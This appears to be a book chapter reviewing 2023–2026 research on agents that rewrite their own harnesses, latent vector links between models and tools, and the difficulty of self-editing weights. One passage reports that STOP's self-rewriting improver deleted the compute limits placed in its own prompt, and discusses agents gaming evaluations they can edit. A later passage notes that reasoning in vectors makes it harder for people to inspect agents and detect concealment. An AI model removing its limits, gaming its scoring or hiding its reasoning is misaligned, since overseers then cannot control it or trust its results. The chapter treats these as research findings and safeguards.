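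## What happens when an agent rewrites its own tools?

An agent can read and edit the harness it runs in, as well as other people's software, such as the libraries and games that models worked on in 2026. Since 2023, researchers have built systems designed to edit their own harnesses. These systems test the third premise of the argument for self-improving AI, that an AI system can change the code of its tools and use the changed version. In all the experiments below, the model's weights stay fixed, so any gain has to come from the software around it.

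*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats changes to the harness and changes to the weights as separate routes to self-improvement. Harness changes are typically faster and easier to reverse, since undoing one may only mean restoring an old file.

### One round of the loop

Most of these systems follow the same procedure, which *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) sets out in outline. With the testing step spelled out, it goes like this:

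1. The agent attempts a set of tasks that a program can mark, and the harness saves a record of every message, tool call and result.
2. A model reads the records, especially those of failed attempts, and looks for causes.
3. The model writes a change to the harness code that should remove one of those causes.
4. The changed agent attempts the tasks.
5. If it does better by a rule that people fixed in advance, the new version replaces the old one. Otherwise the loop discards it.
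6. The next round starts from the surviving version.

In most of this work, the model that reads the records and writes the changes runs in a separate, fixed harness that people designed, so strictly speaking it improves another agent's tools. Only some of the experiments have an agent edit the same software it uses to do the editing.

EURISKO, Lenat's program from the 1980s, also rewrote its own rules, but Ren and colleagues note that it relied heavily on its user to judge the results and prune unproductive rules. Automatic tests now do that job, so the loop can run overnight unattended.

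### From STOP to the Darwin Gödel Machine

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, began with an "improver", a short program that takes a piece of code and a way of scoring it, asks GPT-4 for several better versions, and returns the best one. The improver is itself a piece of code, so they had it improve itself:

I_t = I_{t−1}(û, I_{t−1}, L).

Here L is the language model, I_t is the improver after t rounds, and û is its score, the average result on a set of practice problems. GPT-4 proposed various better search strategies, such as keeping several promising solutions at once. Zelikman and colleagues then tested a fourth-round improver on problems outside the practice set. On 3SAT, a type of logic puzzle, it scored 75.1%, compared with 21.2% for the original improver. On a problem about dividing a network in two, the score rose from 58.7% to 74.2%, but on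 an assignment problem only from 20.6% to 22.1%.

GPT-4 could rewrite the improver to make it better, but when the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral rewrote it, it got worse. Zelikman and colleagues say their system is not fully recursive self-improvement, because the language model itself never changes.

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, let a coding agent called SICA edit its whole codebase. At first SICA could change a file only by rewriting all of it, which was slow and used a lot of tokens. It soon wrote itself tools that change only part of a file. In the ninth round of self-editing, it added a tool that analyses the structure of Python code to find where a name is defined. Each new tool could also help SICA edit its own code in the next round.

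Over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000, SICA's success rate on 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to 53%. The rise was uneven, with rates of 47% in the ninth round, 27% in the thirteenth and 53% in the fourteenth. With only 50 problems, luck can easily move the score by about seven points, and some new versions may really have been worse than the ones before.

SICA gained much less on competition mathematics and advanced science questions. In many attempts, the main agent handed the whole problem to o3-mini, a model trained for reasoning. On its own, o3-mini scored 87% and 79% on the two tests, while the full system averaged 76%. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that the crude reasoning steps SICA had added to its harness interrupted o3-mini's chain of thought. This looks like Yudkowsky's complaint about the mouse, in that a better editing tool helps with editing, but the model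 was already doing the rest of the thinking, so the harness had little to add.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that keeps a family tree of agents. The system is named after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical program, which rewrites its own code only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice for an agent built on a language model, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead.

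In each of 80 rounds, the system picks a parent from its archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes one new feature and writes it into its own code. The archive keeps any version that still runs and can still edit code, even if it scores badly, because a mediocre agent may have a good descendant. The system's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages.

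The Darwin Gödel Machine's approach is close to Sotala's idea of testing changes on copies of a digital mind, but it made 80 copies instead of thousands or millions, and it didn't change the model's weights.

### Self-Harness

The clearest recent case of an agent editing its own harness is *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. The same model, running in the same harness, both attempted the tasks and proposed changes to the harness. The researchers tested MiniMax M2.5, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and GLM-5 to see whether each would arrive at a harness that suited its own weaknesses.

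The improvement process uses records from one set of tasks, the held-in set, and never from the other, the held-out set. Each round has three stages.

In weakness mining, the agent attempts the held-in tasks, and the system groups the failures. Two runs may both run out of time, one during a long download and the other because the agent kept repeating a command that didn't work, and these need different remedies. The system therefore groups failures together only if they match in what the marking program rejected, what the agent did that led to the rejection, and how far its behaviour was the cause.

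In harness proposal, the model receives the groups of failures, the parts of the harness it may edit, examples of behaviour that already works, and summaries of earlier attempts. It writes several different changes, each as small as possible and aimed at one kind of failure. It also records the expected effect of each change and what the change might break.

In proposal validation, each changed harness attempts both sets of tasks. If Δ_in and Δ_ho are the changes in the number of tasks passed on the held-in and held-out sets, the system accepts a proposal only if

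Δ_in ≥ 0, Δ_ho ≥ 0, and max(Δ_in, Δ_ho) > 0.

An edit fails this test if it solves five more held-in tasks but one fewer held-out task, even though the total goes up by four. If several edits pass, the system merges them and starts the next round from the result.

All three models started with a deliberately minimal harness, with a short prompt and basic tools for handling files and running shell commands. They could edit only the file that defines the harness. Hangfan Zhang and colleagues used three benchmarks: Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line jobs for an agent; SWE-bench Verified; and AppWorld, in which an agent operates simulated apps, for instance to request payments from friends. The table gives the percentage of attempts at held-out tasks that succeeded before and after the edits.

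| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 40.5 → 61.9 | 34.8 → 40.9 | 45.6 → 55.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 23.8 → 38.1 | 18.2 → 39.4 | 20.0 → 44.4 |
| GLM-5 | 42.9 → 57.1 | 48.5 → 50.0 | 41.1 → 77.8 |

All nine rates went up, which is less impressive than it sounds because the acceptance rule rejected any edit that lowered the held-out score. An edit that did nothing would have a roughly even chance of scoring no worse on each set, so it would pass by luck a little more than a quarter of the time. The tests were also small. The Terminal-Bench percentages come from 21 held-out tasks with two attempts at each, so MiniMax M2.5 went from 17 successes to 26 out of 42. GLM-5's gain on SWE-bench Verified was one extra success in 66 attempts.

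The true gains are therefore probably somewhat smaller than those in the table. But luck can't explain the largest ones, such as GLM-5's increase from 74 to 140 successes out of 180 on the held-out AppWorld tasks.

### What did the agents change?

The original harness had an instruction for the agent to start by inspecting its workspace and finding the smallest part that needed editing. MiniMax M2.5 replaced it with one to identify the output file the task requires, create a first version as early as possible, and then improve it.

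One Terminal-Bench task shows how such changes helped. The agent had to count the tokens in part of a dataset and write the answer to a file. Under the old harness, it explored the dataset for a long time and stopped without writing the file. Under the new one, it found the relevant part of the data, computed the count, wrote the file and read it back to check. The model could do the count all along, but the marking program checks only the file, so a run that ends without one fails.

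MiniMax M2.5 also switched on a limit that had been off by default. After 50 messages from tools, the harness now sends the agent a message saying it seems to be stuck in a loop and should sum up what it knows and take the smallest remaining step.

The other models had different problems. On one task, Qwen3.5 wrote the program the task asked for, had trouble editing it, and finally deleted it. Its new harness responds to a failed tool call with an instruction to find the missing file and create it at once. In AppWorld, GLM-5 read the first page of a list of transactions and treated it as the whole list. After adding a rule to read every page before changing anything, it found and updated all 12 records in that task.

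Most of these edits are English sentences inside a Python file, similar to the advice an experienced colleague would give a new employee. Few are new tools in the ordinary sense. A person can also write herself such advice, but she then has to remember to follow it, and Otto has to find the right page of his notebook. The harness puts the advice into the model's context window at the start of every run, though the model may still ignore it.

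Sensible advice to an agent can also fail to help. *HarnessMinusMinus* (2026), a technical report on efficient harnesses, describes an edit that gave an agent a checklist of the requirements it had not yet met and a procedure for recovering from tool errors. On tasks so hard that the original harness solved only about 3% of them, the edited harness solved none and used 28% more tokens.

This is why the loop needs so much testing. In the Terminal-Bench experiment, each proposed edit to the harness required 128 runs, two for each of the 64 tasks. *Verify Smarter, Evolve Further* (2026), which compares several such methods, configured Self-Harness for up to 4,800 practice runs, compared with 660 and 300 for two rival methods.

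### Can a model build a harness from almost nothing?

The agents in these experiments all started with a harness that worked. In *HarnessDev*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked six models to build one from a program that could read a model's output, list its tools and keep a log, but had no loop for running an agent and scored zero on every benchmark. The models worked inside finished products, Claude Code or Codex, so they already had tools to build with.

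The best of the resulting harnesses came from Claude Opus 4.8. With Opus 4.8 also running it, it scored 67.8 overall, against 86.2 for harnesses that people had built, according to a summary of *HarnessDev* on Daniel Vaughan's site about Codex. The gap varied a lot between kinds of work:

| Benchmark | Harness built by people | Harness built by Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Pro (programming) | 80.0 | 69.3 |
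| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 92.2 | 52.4 |
| EQ-Bench3 (writing) | 83.7 | 84.6 |
| MLE-bench (data analysis) | 24.0 | 32.9 |

A typical programming harness had about 17,000 lines. Only one of the 18 programming harnesses saved its progress at regular intervals, so the others could lose all their work in a crash.

In the next stage, the models revised their harnesses over ten rounds. Their scores rose by 3.0 points (Opus 4.8) to 13.9 points (Qwen 3.7 Max) on the tasks they could see, but by only 1.4 to 4.4 points on tasks they had not seen. The models also judged their own work poorly, as only two of the nine versions they declared final matched the same model's best score on unseen tasks.

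Wu and colleagues then had a single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, run all the harnesses. On SWE-Pro, the score of the harness that Opus 4.8 had built fell from 69.3% to 33.0%. Some of that drop may be because Gemini is the weaker programmer. Qwen's harness was better at finding facts online with Gemini than with Qwen, probably because Gemini is better at that task. But revisions that had raised GPT-5.5's score on unseen tasks by 3.8 points lowered Gemini's score by 10.3 points with the same harness. A weaker model can't explain that reversal, because Gemini ran the harness both with and without the revisions. It seems that models partly fit a harness to their own habits, as the Self-Harness experiment also suggests.

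### Half the tokens

An agent can also improve its harness by making it cheaper to run. In *SoL-Pi*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) asked an AI system to reduce the number of tokens used by Pi, an existing coding harness. Of the 2.15 billion tokens Pi processed with GPT-5.6 Sol on the final benchmark, 99% were text the model had already seen and the provider had cached.

The research AI read records of another agent's work in Pi and proposed 152 directions for improvement. Its tests took more than 3,000 runs. Four ideas survived:

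- The agent can edit a file and run the tests in one request, where Pi often needed two.
- After the model has received a large tool result twice, the harness replaces it with a short extract and a label that the agent can use to fetch the rest.
- A cheaper model shortens long test logs, and an ordinary program checks that its quotations are exact.
- When the agent finishes a step of its plan, the harness works out whether summarising the conversation would save more than it costs.

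If a tool returns 100 kilobytes of text, about 25,000 tokens, and the agent then needs 20 requests to finish the job, Pi would send the full text 20 times, for a total of 500,000 tokens. With the second of these ideas, the new harness would send the full text twice and then an extract of about 250 tokens 18 times, for a total of 54,500 tokens.

Liu and colleagues tested the four changes on EdgeBench, a benchmark they had kept out of the search. Together, the changes cut the tokens processed by 49.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol and by 44.7% with Opus 5, which the search had never used. The cost fell less, by about a third, because cached tokens are cheap. The average score with GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 44.8 to 42.0, a loss of about 6%, though Liu and colleagues call the scores comparable. The extracts without the other three changes raised the score to 47.2 but saved only 6% of the tokens.

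*HarnessMinusMinus* tested SoL-Pi independently on 32 other tasks. SoL-Pi used 71% fewer tokens than Pi and solved 33% of the tasks, compared with 21% for Pi. But the model solved only slightly fewer tasks with no harness than with SoL-Pi, at about a third of the cost. SoL-Pi's large token saving may therefore partly reflect how wasteful Pi was.

Saving the agent a request slightly reduces delay, one of the five measures of coupling, because the agent sees sooner whether its edit to a file worked. This is an ordinary improvement, since programmers' editors have had a single key for "save and run" for decades.

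### Changing the harness during a job

In the loop, a change takes effect only when the next run begins, after the tests are over. Some newer systems apply changes sooner. *TTHE* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) moves the whole process from before an agent's deployment to while it is working. Prime Agent, a coding harness that Prime Intellect released in August 2026, lets the agent change its own equipment as it works.

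*Prime Agent*, by Karten, Zhang and Thomas, describes two ideas behind the system. The first, which comes from the recursive language models described earlier, is to give the model only one tool, a Python session that stays open for the whole job. The second is to let the agent create, read, update and delete its own prompts, stored skills, memory and helper agents, based on what has happened so far. For example, an agent that has worked out how to run a project's awkward test suite could save the method as a skill and use it ten minutes later.

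With Opus 5, Prime Agent scored 95.5%, above the reported score of human experts, on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle games without instructions. That score is for the model, the Python session and the self-editing combined, so it gives little evidence of how much the self-editing contributed.

Changes in the middle of a job bring the agent closer to how people use tools, since the programmer who speeds up her search program also uses the new version the same afternoon. But these changes skip the test on held-out tasks that protects the loop from bad ideas. An agent that saves a wrong conclusion to its memory at noon will work from it all afternoon.

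### How direct is the access?

A good comparison is a programmer who customises her text editor, the program in which she writes code. Programmers often change which keys do what and write small add-ons for repetitive jobs, and they sometimes edit the editor's source code.

| | Programmer and her editor | Agent and its harness |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth | Screen and keys | Text only, but many pages at a time |
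| Delay | Seconds to try a change, perhaps weeks to know whether it helps | Up to an hour for one of SICA's improvement steps, plus the tests |
| Inspect | All the code, if the editor is open source, but hardly any record of her own habits | The code that people expose to it, and a full record of its own runs, but not its weights |
| Change | Settings, add-ons, source code | One file in Self-Harness, the whole codebase in SICA |
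| Absorb | Weeks of practice | New instructions apply from the next run, but the weights stay the same |

The agent's advantage in bandwidth and delay is mostly the speed that models have in any reading and writing job. But it is likely to be slower than the programmer at judging a change to its tools. The programmer can tell at once that a new key is awkward, while the agent has no such feeling and needs dozens or hundreds of runs to find out whether a change helps.

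The agent's more unusual advantage is that it can inspect a complete record of its own behaviour. Everything it does passes through the harness as text, and a model can read thousands of pages of that text to find recurring mistakes. The programmer could film her screen for a month, but she would never watch all the footage, so she may not know that she tends to explore for too long before she starts writing.

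A person who discovers a bad habit cannot simply replace it. She can stick a note to her monitor, and perhaps after some weeks she will no longer need it. An agent can write a new rule into its source file, and from the next run onwards every copy of the agent starts work with that rule in view. This difference is the strongest support these experiments give to the idea that an agent's tools are closer to it than ours are to us. But the rule is still text, which the model has to read afresh each time. By rewriting its instructions, the system of model and harness has changed part of itself, but the model's weights are the same, so whatever in them made MiniMax M2.5 stop without writing its answer is still there.

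The programmer also decides for herself whether her editor has got better. The agents in these experiments don't, because people choose the tasks, write the rule for keeping a change and build the loop. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents could not edit the code that picks the parents and maintains the archive. SICA chose its next parent by a formula that Robeyns and colleagues had written, which scores each attempt as

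U = 0.5 × p + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 s),

where p is the mark between 0 and 1, and costs or times above the limits count as the limit. An agent that solves a problem for $2 in two minutes gets 0.85. One that gives up immediately gets 0.5, about the same as one that solves it for $10 in just under five minutes. With different weights, the same loop would have favoured different agents.

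There is good reason to keep the evaluation out of the agent's reach, because an agent that can edit it can most easily raise its score by making the evaluation easier. Zelikman and colleagues at first wrote the limits on computing time and model calls into the improver's own prompt, but later versions of the improver deleted them. They then moved the limits into the scoring function, outside the code that the improver was rewriting. Liu and colleagues likewise fixed their measures before the search began and kept them out of the research AI's control so that it couldn't game them.

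Lilian Weng, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, thinks models may eventually absorb many of today's harness improvements, but that "the need to specify goals and context will not disappear," according to NeuronFeed's *lilian weng maps harness engineering as path to ai self improvement*.

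## Can a tool be connected to a model without passing through text?

In all the experiments on self-editing harnesses, whatever the agents changed still reached the model as text. Some researchers have tried a more direct connection, called a latent interface, which feeds a tool's internal numbers straight into the model's computation. This is the tightest coupling to a separate tool built so far.

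### Where the numbers go in

A language model computes only with vectors, which are lists of numbers. It has a table with one vector for each token in its vocabulary. In Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, each vector is 5,120 numbers long. The model replaces each input token with its vector, and 40 layers then adjust each vector based on the ones before it. The last layer's output vector determines the next token.

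The model's layers can process any vector of the right length, whatever its source. A chess engine built on a neural network also works in vectors, and these can enter the same layers once a learned projection converts them into a form the model can use. The projection is a small network trained for this purpose.

```
tool's text    -> tokens -> table of vectors --+

+--> model's layers -> next token
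tool's vectors -> learned projection ----------+
```

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tools Need Not Speak in Text*, compare how much each route could carry at most. With a vocabulary of V tokens, n tokens can carry

n × log₂ V bits.

If each vector has d usable numbers, and the model can distinguish B values of each, m vectors can carry

m × d × log₂ B bits.

A token from a vocabulary of 150,000 can carry at most about 17 bits. A vector could carry up to 200 bits even if only 100 of its numbers were usable, with four distinguishable values each. It would take experiments to find out whether a model can learn to use the extra capacity.

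### Building in a calculator

Early experiments used a simple tool, the calculator. The models in *Toolformer* (2023) called it by writing a request such as [Calculator(723 / 252)] in the middle of a sentence. *IGC* (2025) put the calculator inside the model. One trained part picks the numbers out of the text, a calculator running on the same chip does the arithmetic, and another trained part uses the result to alter the tokens that follow.

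*The Bicameral Model* (2026) describes two language models running side by side, with a link between their internal vectors. When the second model writes calc(564\*848), the software adds 478272 to its text. The main model never receives that number as text, and the result can influence it only through the link. The same arrangement worked with a Python interpreter and a program that solves logic puzzles.

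A calculator's answer is a few digits, which text can represent exactly, so a latent link can save some time but can't improve the answer. The case for a latent link is stronger when the tool computes much more than text can easily express.

### LLAMIA and the chess engine

Chess engines are much stronger than any human player but can't explain their moves, while language models play badly despite being trained on a great deal of writing about chess. *Exploring Collaboration Between a Language and a Non-Language Agent* (S I, Singh and colleagues, 2026) combines the language model Qwen3 with Leela Chess Zero, a strong open-source engine, in a system called LLAMIA.

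While it reasons, the language model can query the engine about the current position or the position after a move it is considering. The engine returns a text summary of about 150 tokens, which lists its preferred moves with its probability of playing each and its evaluation of each. In LLAMIA, the model also receives 32 vectors projected from the engine's second-to-last layer. For comparison, S I and colleagues trained a second version, LLAMIA-Verb, in the same way but with only the text summary.

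Training had two stages, and the engine stayed fixed throughout. In the first, only the projection was trained, on 5 million positions, to produce vectors from which the language model could name the engine's preferred moves. In the second, the projection and the language model were trained together by trial and error on the tasks themselves.

| Task (14-billion-weight model) | Text summary only | Summary and vectors |
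|---|---|---|
| Predict the move a person of a given strength played | 45% | 53% |
| The same for grandmasters, players short of time and mismatched opponents | 39% | 49% |
| Rank puzzles by difficulty (correlation with players' results) | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Rank puzzles by interest (correlation with players' votes) | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| Explain a move (overlap with a human explanation, out of 100) | 33.2 | 45.8 |
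| Comment on a whole game (another model's mark, out of 1) | 0.40 | 0.75 |

The gap between LLAMIA and the text-only version is smallest for predicting moves, where a list of good moves already contains most of the relevant information, and largest for judging which puzzles people find interesting. For puzzle interest, a larger text-only model didn't close the gap. LLAMIA with 4 billion weights scored 0.38, far above the text-only version with 14 billion.

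Several checks suggest that the gain comes from the engine's internal state. When S I and colleagues filled the 32 places with vectors from a different program that encodes chess positions, the system did worse than LLAMIA-Verb on five of the six tasks and no better on the sixth, puzzle interest. When they swapped 8 of the 32 vectors for vectors from unrelated positions, the correlation for puzzle interest fell from 0.52 to 0.38. The vectors alone did almost as well as the vectors and the text summary together.

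Twelve skilled players also read each system's comments on a position and then estimated who was winning. In complicated positions, their estimates correlated with a strong engine's evaluation at 0.69 after they read LLAMIA's comments and 0.28 after they read LLAMIA-Verb's. In simple positions, the correlations were almost equal (0.82 and 0.79).

The vectors also changed how the model used the engine. LLAMIA-Verb mostly adopted the engine's first choice, whatever the task. When commenting on games, LLAMIA often tried an alternative move, queried the engine about the result and compared the two positions. It still consulted the engine less often on average (1.9 times per question versus 2.9) and took less time (1.4 seconds versus 2.2).

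The exact numbers are uncertain because the paper's tables give different values for some of LLAMIA's scores, such as 49% and 57% for the unusual games, though LLAMIA is ahead in every version. The comparison also depends on how good the text summary was. S I and colleagues attribute the result for puzzle interest to the engine's probabilities for all the possible moves and the way its evaluation varies between them, which the summary left out. But the engine could have written down many of these numbers in a few hundred more tokens. The experiment shows that vectors beat a short summary, but not that they beat the best text the engine could have produced.

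The approach also worked with a Go engine. With only 8,000 training positions, the version with vectors predicted 48% to 50% of human moves, compared with 36% to 39% for the text-only version.

### Squeezing search results into vectors

Most tools that agents use already produce text, but they produce too much of it. Liu and colleagues found that search results made up 96.7% of an agent's context by its fourth step. Their system, Coca-Cola, replaces each result with 128 vectors.

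A small language model reads the question, the agent's latest reasoning and the search result, and an adapter turns what it has computed into vectors for the agent. The agent's own weights stay fixed. Training tries to make the agent do the same thing next whether it receives the vectors or the full text, by minimising

λ₁ × D(p_full, p_latent) + λ₂ × CE(y, p_latent).

Here p_full and p_latent are the agent's probabilities for its next action given the full text and given the vectors, and D measures how far apart they are. CE penalizes giving a low probability to y, the action the agent took in a recorded run. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ weight the two terms. Neither term rewards preserving the text itself.

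Liu and colleagues tested two agents on four sets of questions that require web searches. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the correct one exactly.

| Questions | Qwen3.5, full text | Qwen3.5, vectors | GLM-4.7-Flash, full text | GLM-4.7-Flash, vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 23.7 | 24.8 | 21.5 | 23.5 |
| TriviaQA | 56.1 | 59.2 | 41.5 | 51.5 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 17.3 | 24.0 | 26.5 | 28.0 |
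| HotpotQA | 11.0 | 25.7 | 20.5 | 23.5 |

The agents used 70% to 89% fewer tokens and finished 24% to 56% sooner. They probably gave more correct answers because the vectors left out irrelevant material. One question was what type of design the furniture maker Jens Risom introduced. With the full text, the agent searched twice and answered "Mid-Century Modern", a style that many of the pages mentioned. With vectors, it searched once and correctly answered "Scandinavian design".

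The scores are low, however, and some of the gains are small. The GLM scores are all multiples of half a point, which suggests about 200 questions per set, so the gain on 2WikiMultiHopQA would be three questions. Rival methods sometimes did better. On TriviaQA with Qwen3.5, vectors trained to preserve the original text scored 61.8%. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, deleting less informative words scored slightly higher on a measure that credits partly correct answers. A written summary saved slightly more tokens in three of the eight comparisons, though it gave fewer correct answers.

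The compression also depends on what the agent needs at the time. When the small model received only the search result, without the question or the agent's reasoning, the GLM agent's score on Natural Questions fell from 23.5% to 18.3%. The compression may therefore drop a detail that seems useless now, and an agent that needs it later would have to search again. This matters little for trivia questions but could matter a lot in programming, where the agent may need the exact name of a variable. Liu and colleagues tested only web search.

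### What gets through between agents?

If vectors can carry a tool's output, they might also carry messages between agents. In a system called LatentMAS, copies of one model act in turn as planner, critic, refiner and judge. The first three each run 20 steps of computation in vectors, and only the judge produces text. The system needs no training because a fixed formula converts the model's output vectors into vectors it can take as input.

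Earlier reports of gains from such systems compared them with a single agent. Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, pointed out that the extra agents also bring extra instructions, which might help by themselves. So they added a version in which the judge gets the other agents' instructions but no vectors. The table shows the average percentage correct on seven benchmarks.

| What the judge receives | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
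|---|---|---|
| No other agents | 77.1 | 79.1 |
| The other agents' instructions | 79.2 | 81.6 |
| The instructions and vectors | 72.9 | 64.2 |
| The instructions and written messages | 80.6 | 83.0 |

The instructions helped a little, but the vectors hurt performance, most of all in programming. On one coding benchmark, the larger model's score fell from 81.7% to 29.9%. The model did better when Yang and colleagues replaced all the vectors with zeros (82.6% on average) than when it received the real ones.

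Most of the larger model's drop came from the conversion formula, which translates poorly between Qwen3-8B's separate tables for reading and writing tokens. Without the formula, the average recovered to 81.5%, still no better than with the instructions alone. The smaller model uses the same table for both, so the conversion was almost exact, but its average still fell from 79.5% with one step in vectors to 64.3% with 80 steps.

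Yang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to guess a science question's subject from the planner's vectors, which kept the general topic but lost the detail. From the larger model's first vector, the classifier scored 89 out of 100 at identifying the broad field (physics, chemistry or biology) and 47 at identifying the narrower specialty. From all 20 vectors, it scored 62 and 23. In a system that wrote its messages as text, the scores rose over the same stretch, to 95 and 62.

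These results come from one untrained method and small models. LLAMIA and Coca-Cola both trained their links, and the comparison suggests that training matters a lot.

### Agents that think in vectors

Other systems keep text for the tools and use vectors for the agent's own reasoning. Normally a model picks a token after each step and turns it back into a vector for the next one. Zou, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reasoning Agents*, let their HybridAgent skip the token. If h is the vector that comes out of the last layer, the next input is

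e = h + W₂σ(W₁h),

where W₁ and W₂ are tables of numbers set in training and σ is a simple fixed function. The correction moves h towards the kind of vector the model expects as input. The agent chooses when to start thinking this way, and goes back to text to call a tool or give its answer.

On GAIA, a test of questions that require several steps and tools, the version of HybridAgent with 8 billion weights scored 43.7%, compared with 38.8% for the best text-only agent of the same size. HybridAgent also ran 1.8 to 2.6 times as fast as text-only agents. Its vectors matter, since its score on a mathematics test fell from 84.6% to 44.8% when Zou and colleagues replaced them with vectors from a different problem.

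But the vectors may not contain much that words couldn't express. When Zou and colleagues replaced each vector with that of the nearest ordinary token, the score fell only to 82.6%. HybridAgent's reasoning in vectors may therefore be closer to very terse notes than to a richer language, and most of the benefit may come from leaving things out.

*Adaptive Latent Agentic Reasoning*, by Jung, Shi and colleagues (2026), describes a system called ALAR that replaces written reasoning with four vectors on routine turns and returns to writing when a decision is hard. It learned to do this by reproducing the actions it had taken after reasoning in words. On search questions, the version with 7 billion weights generated 43.6% fewer tokens, and its accuracy fell from 42.7% to 41.7%. On a test of tool calls, a different model generated 84.6% fewer tokens, and its accuracy rose from 86.1% to 89.2%. ALAR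 wrote out its reasoning most often on the first turn, when it had to make a plan. On one set of questions, it used vectors on 44% of first turns and on 93% of turns from the fifth onwards.

HybridAgent and ALAR shorten the delay between tool calls, but they don't connect the tools to the model any more directly.

### What a latent link costs

A latent link joins one particular model to one particular tool, so anyone who replaces either has to train the link again. S I and colleagues tried LLAMIA with five engines and had to train a new projection from scratch for each. Coca-Cola's adapter produces vectors for one agent's layers that would be of little use in another's. With 5 models and 20 tools, linking every pair would take 100 projections, while 20 written descriptions would serve all five models.

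Training takes little computing at this scale. The largest LLAMIA took about 23 hours to train on a single graphics processor, about 6% more than the text-only version. The bigger obstacle is that the method requires the model's weights, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't release. S I and colleagues suggest using LLAMIA as a go-between that would exchange vectors with the engine and text with the closed model.

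Vectors are also harder for people to check. Yang and colleagues warn that errors can spread between agents without leaving a written trace, and Jung and colleagues list the loss of readable reasoning among ALAR's limitations. Zou and colleagues are more optimistic, because anyone with access to HybridAgent's internals can translate each vector into its nearest token and read the result. They also had other models predict, from the visible text alone, whether the agent's answer was right, and the predictions were about as good as for agents that wrote everything out. But they didn't test whether the models could spot an agent that was concealing something, which is much harder than spotting a mistaken answer.

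As far as published work shows, latent links to tools have been used only in research, and on models much smaller than the leading ones. S I and colleagues wrote in 2026 that language models and the specialised agents they direct communicate "entirely through natural language". Zou and colleagues had to extend the software that runs models because existing versions could not switch between text and vectors over several turns. A company could be using such links in a closed product without announcing it.

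Models that take pictures as input commonly use the same mechanism, though. A network turns the picture into vectors, and LLAMIA's projection copies this design. An agent that looks at a screenshot may therefore already receive something other than text, although it receives a picture of the tool, not the tool's internal state.

### Is a looser connection better for improvement?

A text connection is a very good interface in Clark's sense because either side is easy to replace. LLAMIA's connection is a poor interface and comes closer to what Clark called incorporation, because training changed the model's weights to suit the engine. On the five measures of coupling, LLAMIA gains in bandwidth and absorption, but the engine becomes harder to change. The monkey with electrodes in its brain had the same problem, since it had to practise again after the experimenters added a robot arm.

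This matters for a system that tries to improve itself, because it has to try many changes and most of them fail. The search behind SoL-Pi, the cheaper coding harness, covered 152 ideas and kept four. If each idea had required retraining on the scale of LLAMIA's, the retraining alone would have taken about 3,400 hours on one graphics processor, and far more with a leading model. If testing a change takes one day and retraining the link takes two more, the tightly coupled system gets one round of improvement for every three that the loosely coupled one gets, so each round has to achieve three times as much to keep up.

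Text also helps a system find its own faults. When agents improve their harnesses, a model starts by reading the records of failed runs. If the tool's results had arrived as vectors, the records would lack the part that might explain the failure, unless someone had also trained a reliable way to read the vectors.

Parts that communicate in text can still work better with one model than another, as some of the harness revisions that helped GPT-5.5 made Gemini 3.1 Pro worse. Tightly linked systems can also benefit from better parts. LLAMIA's average score across its tasks rose from 38.7 with the weakest engine to 56.9 with the strongest, after S I and colleagues retrained the system for each. A tight link is probably worthwhile when the tool rarely changes and computes far more than text can convey, as a chess engine does. Text is better suited to an agent's own search scripts, which it may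 rewrite several times in a week.

The argument for self-improving AI depends on a system that can easily change its tools and also does much of its thinking through them. Present methods make it hard to have both, because tools connected through text are easier to change, while latent connections let the system do more of its thinking through its tools. A system could avoid this trade-off if it could retrain its own latent connections quickly and with little compute, but it would then be changing weights as well as code.

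## Can an AI change its own weights as directly as its tools?

When an agent rewrites its harness, its weights don't change. This doesn't surprise critics of the argument for self-improving AI, because they think an agent that can edit code has access only to the software around its mind, not to the mind itself. Yudkowsky and Sotala imagined an AI that could read its own source code, but a language model's skill lies in billions of weights, which nobody, including the model, can read as a program.

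A language model runs on some readable code, a short program that mostly multiplies large tables of numbers. But the program would run just as well with random weights and produce gibberish, so by reading the code an AI can learn almost nothing about what it knows or how it reasons.

### A file that anyone can edit

A model's weights are stored in a file as a long list of numbers. Software can copy the file exactly, change any single number in it, and restore the old version if the result is worse. An agent built on an open-weight model could do this to its own file, but an agent built on Claude normally can't, because Anthropic keeps the file on its servers.

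The hard part is knowing which weights to change. The file has no section labelled "memory" that an AI could edit to improve its memory. Trial and error would take too long. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model from Alibaba, has about 800 million weights, so testing a single change to each one would take about 25 years at one second per test, and most useful changes probably involve many weights at once.

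A neuroscientist with a complete wiring diagram of her own brain, including the strength of every connection, still wouldn't know how to improve her memory. Sotala made the same point about a brain copied into software. An AI has the advantage that it can test a change on a copy of itself and discard the copy, but it knows no better than she does which change to try.

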